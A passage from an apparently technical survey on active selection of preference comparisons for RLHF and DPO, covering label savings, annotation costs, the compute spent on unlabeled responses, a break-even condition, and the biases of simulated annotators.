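CoAct comes closer because half of its checks go to labels it classifies as reliable. In the last round with Llama-3-8B, 83 to 87 percent of the labels selected for these checks were wrong, a substantially higher rate than for randomly chosen ones. But a label can count as reliable when only four of eight answers agree, so many of these errors may not have been very confident. CoAct also targets unfamiliar questions, while a bias toward formatting could affect familiar ones just as much. Because the selected labels aren't a random sample, their error rate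 doesn't show how many of the remaining labels are wrong.

Once an audit finds a pattern in the AI judge's errors, the developer can send all similar comparisons to people or try to correct the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges up to eight labeled examples along with each new comparison. If some of those examples come from an audit, one human correction can affect many later AI labels.

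## How much annotation is saved

Most papers on active selection measure savings by counting the labels each method needs to reach the same performance, or by comparing performance after the same number of labels. A few measure computation instead.

If random selection needs $N$ labels to reach a score and active selection needs $n$, the saving is $1 - n/N$ as a percentage, or $N/n$ as a multiple. BAL-PM's 33 percent saving is a factor of 1.5, and a tenfold gain means 90 percent fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier work on active exploration for language models reports gains of two to five times, or 50 to 80 percent fewer labels.

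### A small gain can be a large saving

Suppose that active selection always gives a win rate one point higher than random selection with the same number of labels. In this invented example, random selection improves quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 71 percent only at 32,000 labels:

| Labels | Random | Active | Labels random selection needs to match active | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
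| 1,000 | 60% | 61% | 1,170 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 67% | 2,670 | 25% |
| 4,000 | 69% | 70% | 8,000 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 70% | 71% | 32,000 | 75% |

The gain in win rate is the same in every row, but the saving in labels grows from 14 to 75 percent. For a small gain $\Delta w$, the number of labels saved is roughly

$$N - n \approx \frac{\Delta w}{w'(n)},$$

where $w'(n)$ is the slope of random selection's curve, the win rate that one more label adds. As the slope approaches 0, even a tiny gain is worth a huge number of labels.

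When the curve is flat, small errors in the win rate also become large errors in the estimated label saving. If the active win rate at 4,000 labels could be off by a point in either direction, the true saving could be anything from 0 to 88 percent. Xie and colleagues warned that a different random seed can change a win rate by 3 to 4 points, so a saving estimated from a single run on such a curve is very weak evidence.

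Real curves of reward-model performance against number of labels can be very flat. When *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million uncurated comparisons to its initial data, the reward model hardly improved. Against that curve, any selection method that visibly improved the model would seem to save millions of labels.

The estimated saving also depends on the baseline's endpoint. Melikidze and colleagues report that DPO with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beats DPO with 60,000 random ones, a saving of 83 to 92 percent. But random selection raised the average score by only 0.046 in total, and it may have achieved most of that with far fewer than 60,000 labels, in which case the saving would be smaller. Random selection never reached the higher scores that DRTS eventually did, so no saving can be calculated at those scores. For reward models, the curve rises more gradually,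 and active selection needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset collected without it, a saving of about a third.

### The main claims

In this table, "same training" means the baseline was trained the same way but on randomly chosen comparisons. "Weaker pipeline" means the baseline also lacked some other improvement.

| Method | Baseline | Annotator | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
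| Information-directed exploration (Asghari and colleagues) | Offline RLHF, weaker pipeline | Reward model | Labels for equal win rate | Under 20,000 against 200,000 |
| SEA (Singhal and colleagues) | Passive online DPO, weaker pipeline | Reward model | Win rate of 8B model | 44.4% against 40.5%, with 29% fewer labels |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB (Melikidze and colleagues) | Random, same training | AI judge | Labels for a higher DPO score | 5,000–10,000 against 60,000 |
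| BAL-PM (Melo and colleagues) | Random, same training | Existing human labels | Labels for equal prediction of human choices | 33% fewer; 68% on news articles |
| APL (Muldrew and colleagues) | Random, same training | GPT-4 | Win rate at 256 labels, film reviews | 82% against 76% |
| APL (Oh and colleagues) | Random, same training | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate with equal labels | Random ahead in 17 of 27 settings |
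| ADPO, threshold method | DPO on every label | Existing labels | Labels for a similar score | 16,000 against 62,000 |
| RLTHF (Xu and colleagues) | Human labels only | Altered human labels | Win rate on dialogues | 58.1% against 55.7%, with 6% of the human labels |
| DOTA (Zhang and colleagues) | Every question | Reward model | Computation for a similar score | About one third |

The tenfold saving at the top includes the effect of online training. Asghari and colleagues plot the fairer baseline, online RLHF with random pairs, but don't say how many labels active selection saved relative to it.

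Comparisons with training on all the data have a similar problem, because a random subset might have done equally well. Zhang and colleagues also claim to use half the computation of earlier selection methods, but those methods generate responses to every question before choosing any. Avoiding that step saves computation however the questions are chosen.

The experiments that compare methods under the same training are better evidence about selection, but their results disagree. They range from a large saving when 30 different models wrote the responses to no consistent gain when the model being trained wrote them. None of the experiments in the table had people label comparisons as the method selected them.

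### What one comparison costs

The price of a label varies more than the savings do. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, 5,000 human labels cost $416, or about 8 cents each. Labeling 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Each label covers one short comment, so it probably costs less than a comparison between two long responses.

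*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates the cost of a comparison at 10 to 70 cents. Each judgment took 10 seconds to 5 minutes, and a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Some of the paper's authors annotated without pay, so a developer who had to hire everyone might pay more.

Difficult comparisons take longer still. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately hard request. At the £9 an hour that the hate-speech study paid, each choice would cost about $1.40 in wages. The average excludes unusually long times, to limit the effect of breaks and distractions, so the paid time could be longer. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which collected preferences about answers to questions on images and video, reports an average of over 8 minutes per question for one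 group of long image tasks.

The text-span study also saved annotation by having people mark the passages they liked and disliked in both responses. This increased the average time by only 9 percent, to 455 seconds, and each disliked passage provided another training pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. The extra pairs are synthetic and come from the same two responses, so they don't provide ten times as much information. But a developer with a fixed number of annotator hours could gain more by asking for extra detail than by choosing comparisons more carefully.

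AI labels vary in price as well. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates that an AI label costs 0.1 to 1 cent per example and a human label costs 50 cents to $1, a range it takes from a 2021 paper. Reasoning makes an AI judge much slower. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used scored about 12,000 samples an hour without reasoning and about 800 with it.

### Responses that nobody labels

Label counts do not include the computing needed to generate the responses to choose from. Random selection needs two responses per prompt, while Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 and leave 28 unlabeled. They say that their method mainly saves annotation and that generating so many responses takes substantial computing.

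Their figures allow a rough estimate. They generated and judged all 30 responses to every prompt, and each of these steps took about half the computing. Generating a response therefore cost about as much as judging it, on average. If each counts as one unit, the totals would be:

| Selection | Generated | Judged | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 60,000 comparisons | 120,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
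| DRTS, 10,000 comparisons | 300,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 |
| DRTS, 5,000 comparisons | 150,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

With an AI judge, DRTS could therefore cost a third more or a third less than random selection, depending on whether it needs 10,000 or 5,000 comparisons. The estimate leaves out the ensemble, which adds to the cost of DRTS, and DPO training, which takes longer with 60,000 comparisons. With human annotators, the smaller number of labels would matter much more.

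Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to query before generating any responses. Their pool of five large and five small models is a step toward this. With ten responses per prompt, 10,000 comparisons would take 120,000 units, half as many as 60,000 randomly selected comparisons. But the smaller pool also produced a smaller gain after DPO.

Developing a selection method takes compute and sometimes extra labels. The whole project used about 200,000 GPU hours, including failed and preliminary experiments, and tuned several settings separately for different selection rules. A developer who reuses the published settings can avoid most of this work, but someone in a new field may have to repeat part of it. Tuning can also use labels that aren't counted in the label budget, as it did for BAL-PM.

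### When selection pays for itself

Active selection saves money if

$$(N - n)\,p > C + D,$$

where $p$ is the price of a label, $C$ is the cost of the added computing and $D$ is the cost of the delay. The number of labels saved, multiplied by their price, has to exceed everything that selection adds.

Suppose random selection needs 10,000 labels and active selection needs 6,700, the same 33 percent saving as BAL-PM's. Oh and colleagues measured 180.93 seconds per cycle of selecting and training for APL, and 8.95 seconds for random selection. Their settings suggest 64 comparisons per cycle. At those rates, active selection would take 5.3 hours on one GPU and random selection 0.4 hours. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, the extra 4.9 hours would cost about $19.

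Human annotators may also have to wait while the model trains and selects the next batch. If 20 people wait for the additional 4.9 hours, the developer pays for 97 hours of waiting without getting any labels. The calculation below uses $12 an hour for crowdworkers, about what the hate-speech study paid, and assumes $100 an hour and $10 per label for experts.

| Annotator | Price per label | Value of 3,300 labels | Added computing | Paid waiting | Net saving |
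|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, low estimate | $0.001 | $3 | $19 | $0 | −$16 |
| AI, high estimate | $0.01 | $33 | $19 | $0 | $14 |
| Crowdworker | $0.50 | $1,650 | $19 | $1,170 | $460 |
| Expert | $10 | $33,000 | $19 | $9,750 | $23,200 |

Without any waiting, selection breaks even at about 0.6 cents per label, which is within the price range for AI labels. Selection clearly pays for itself with expert labels. With crowdworkers, waiting uses up most of the saving. The developer can reduce the wait by selecting the next batch while people are still labeling the current one, but the selection then uses a slightly outdated model.

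Larger batches also reduce waiting. A team that labels 2,500 comparisons a week could retrain over the weekend, and needing 3,300 fewer labels would save more than a week of annotation. But the model would then select each batch using week-old information, and larger batches made D-optimal selection less effective in Shen and colleagues' tests.

The example combines one method's label savings with another's running time, so it illustrates the condition but doesn't estimate what either method would save. Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from APL. If a method needs as many labels as random selection, $N - n$ is 0 and the added computing loses money whatever the price of a label.

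The condition also assumes that every comparison costs the same. If the selected comparisons take longer to judge, their price $p'$ is higher, and the condition becomes

$$Np - np' > C + D.$$

If 6,700 selected labels replace 10,000 random ones, the saving in annotation time disappears when each selected comparison takes 1.5 times as long. This could easily happen with a rule that favors close pairs. An experiment that counts labels without measuring annotation time wouldn't detect it.

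### How simulated annotators can flatter a method

A simulated annotator takes no longer over a hard comparison than an easy one, and it doesn't get tired or skip questions. The reward model still has to learn the simulated preferences, but its assumption about the noise in them is correct. For example, the simulator of Asghari and colleagues draws its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the reward model assumes in training.

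If a close pair has a true margin of 0.2 in favor of the shorter response, the simulator picks that response 55 percent of the time, so about 400 independent labels would usually be enough to show which response is better. But if people lean toward longer answers when they find it hard to decide, and this shifts the margin by 0.4, they pick the shorter response only 45 percent of the time. More labels then make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer. Active selection with a simulator can't reveal this problem unless the simulator has the same bias.

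Simulated annotators that always pick the better response also make a method look better than it is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would pick the better response only about 52 percent of the time at a true margin of 0.1. Close pairs are therefore much more useful in the simulation than they would be with people, which favors rules that select them.

A single simulator also has only one set of preferences, while human annotators differ. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), these differences make it hard to check the quality of preference labels, because there is no correct answer to compare the labels with. If half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the average is 50 percent, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart. Asking more people wouldn't settle which response is better, but it would help a developer who wanted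 to model the two groups separately.

People's preferences can form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards under the Bradley-Terry model can produce such a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says that cycles tend to occur among near ties, on subjective tasks and where groups of annotators disagree.

A selection rule that looks for the reward model's mistakes may find these cases. The Skywork pipeline trains a reward model, tests it on human-verified comparisons, and retrieves new comparisons similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. The researchers report that this led them to regions with cycles, near ties and misleading patterns. Some of these comparisons may have been very useful for training the reward model, while others may have had no stable answer.

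Suppose random errors affect 10 percent of labels on randomly chosen comparisons but 25 percent on actively chosen ones. If an error rate of $\epsilon$ multiplies a label's information by $(1-2\epsilon)^2$, as it does for ties, the factors are 0.64 and 0.25. An actively chosen comparison would have to be 2.6 times as informative as a random one, before counting errors, to be equally useful. A simulation with the same error rate for both would not include this extra loss of information.

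The Skywork team discarded some pairs because they were so ambiguous that human annotators couldn't decide between the responses. In one kind of example, the user's question was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. The team therefore gave priority to objective comparisons with little controversy. A rule that selects close pairs could instead favor the ambiguous ones, and annotators would be paid for comparisons that produce no label.

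The team also had its human-verified comparisons labeled again. People without AI tools agreed with the original labels on 81 percent of objective comparisons and 76 percent of subjective ones. AI models working alone agreed on 75 and 63 percent. The larger gap on subjective comparisons suggests that results with AI annotators may be a poorer guide to human labeling where taste matters more. With human guidance and examples retrieved for similar comparisons, agreement rose to 93 and 84 percent. The test compares ways of labeling, not ways of choosing what to label, so it doesn't show how many human judgments random selection would have required.
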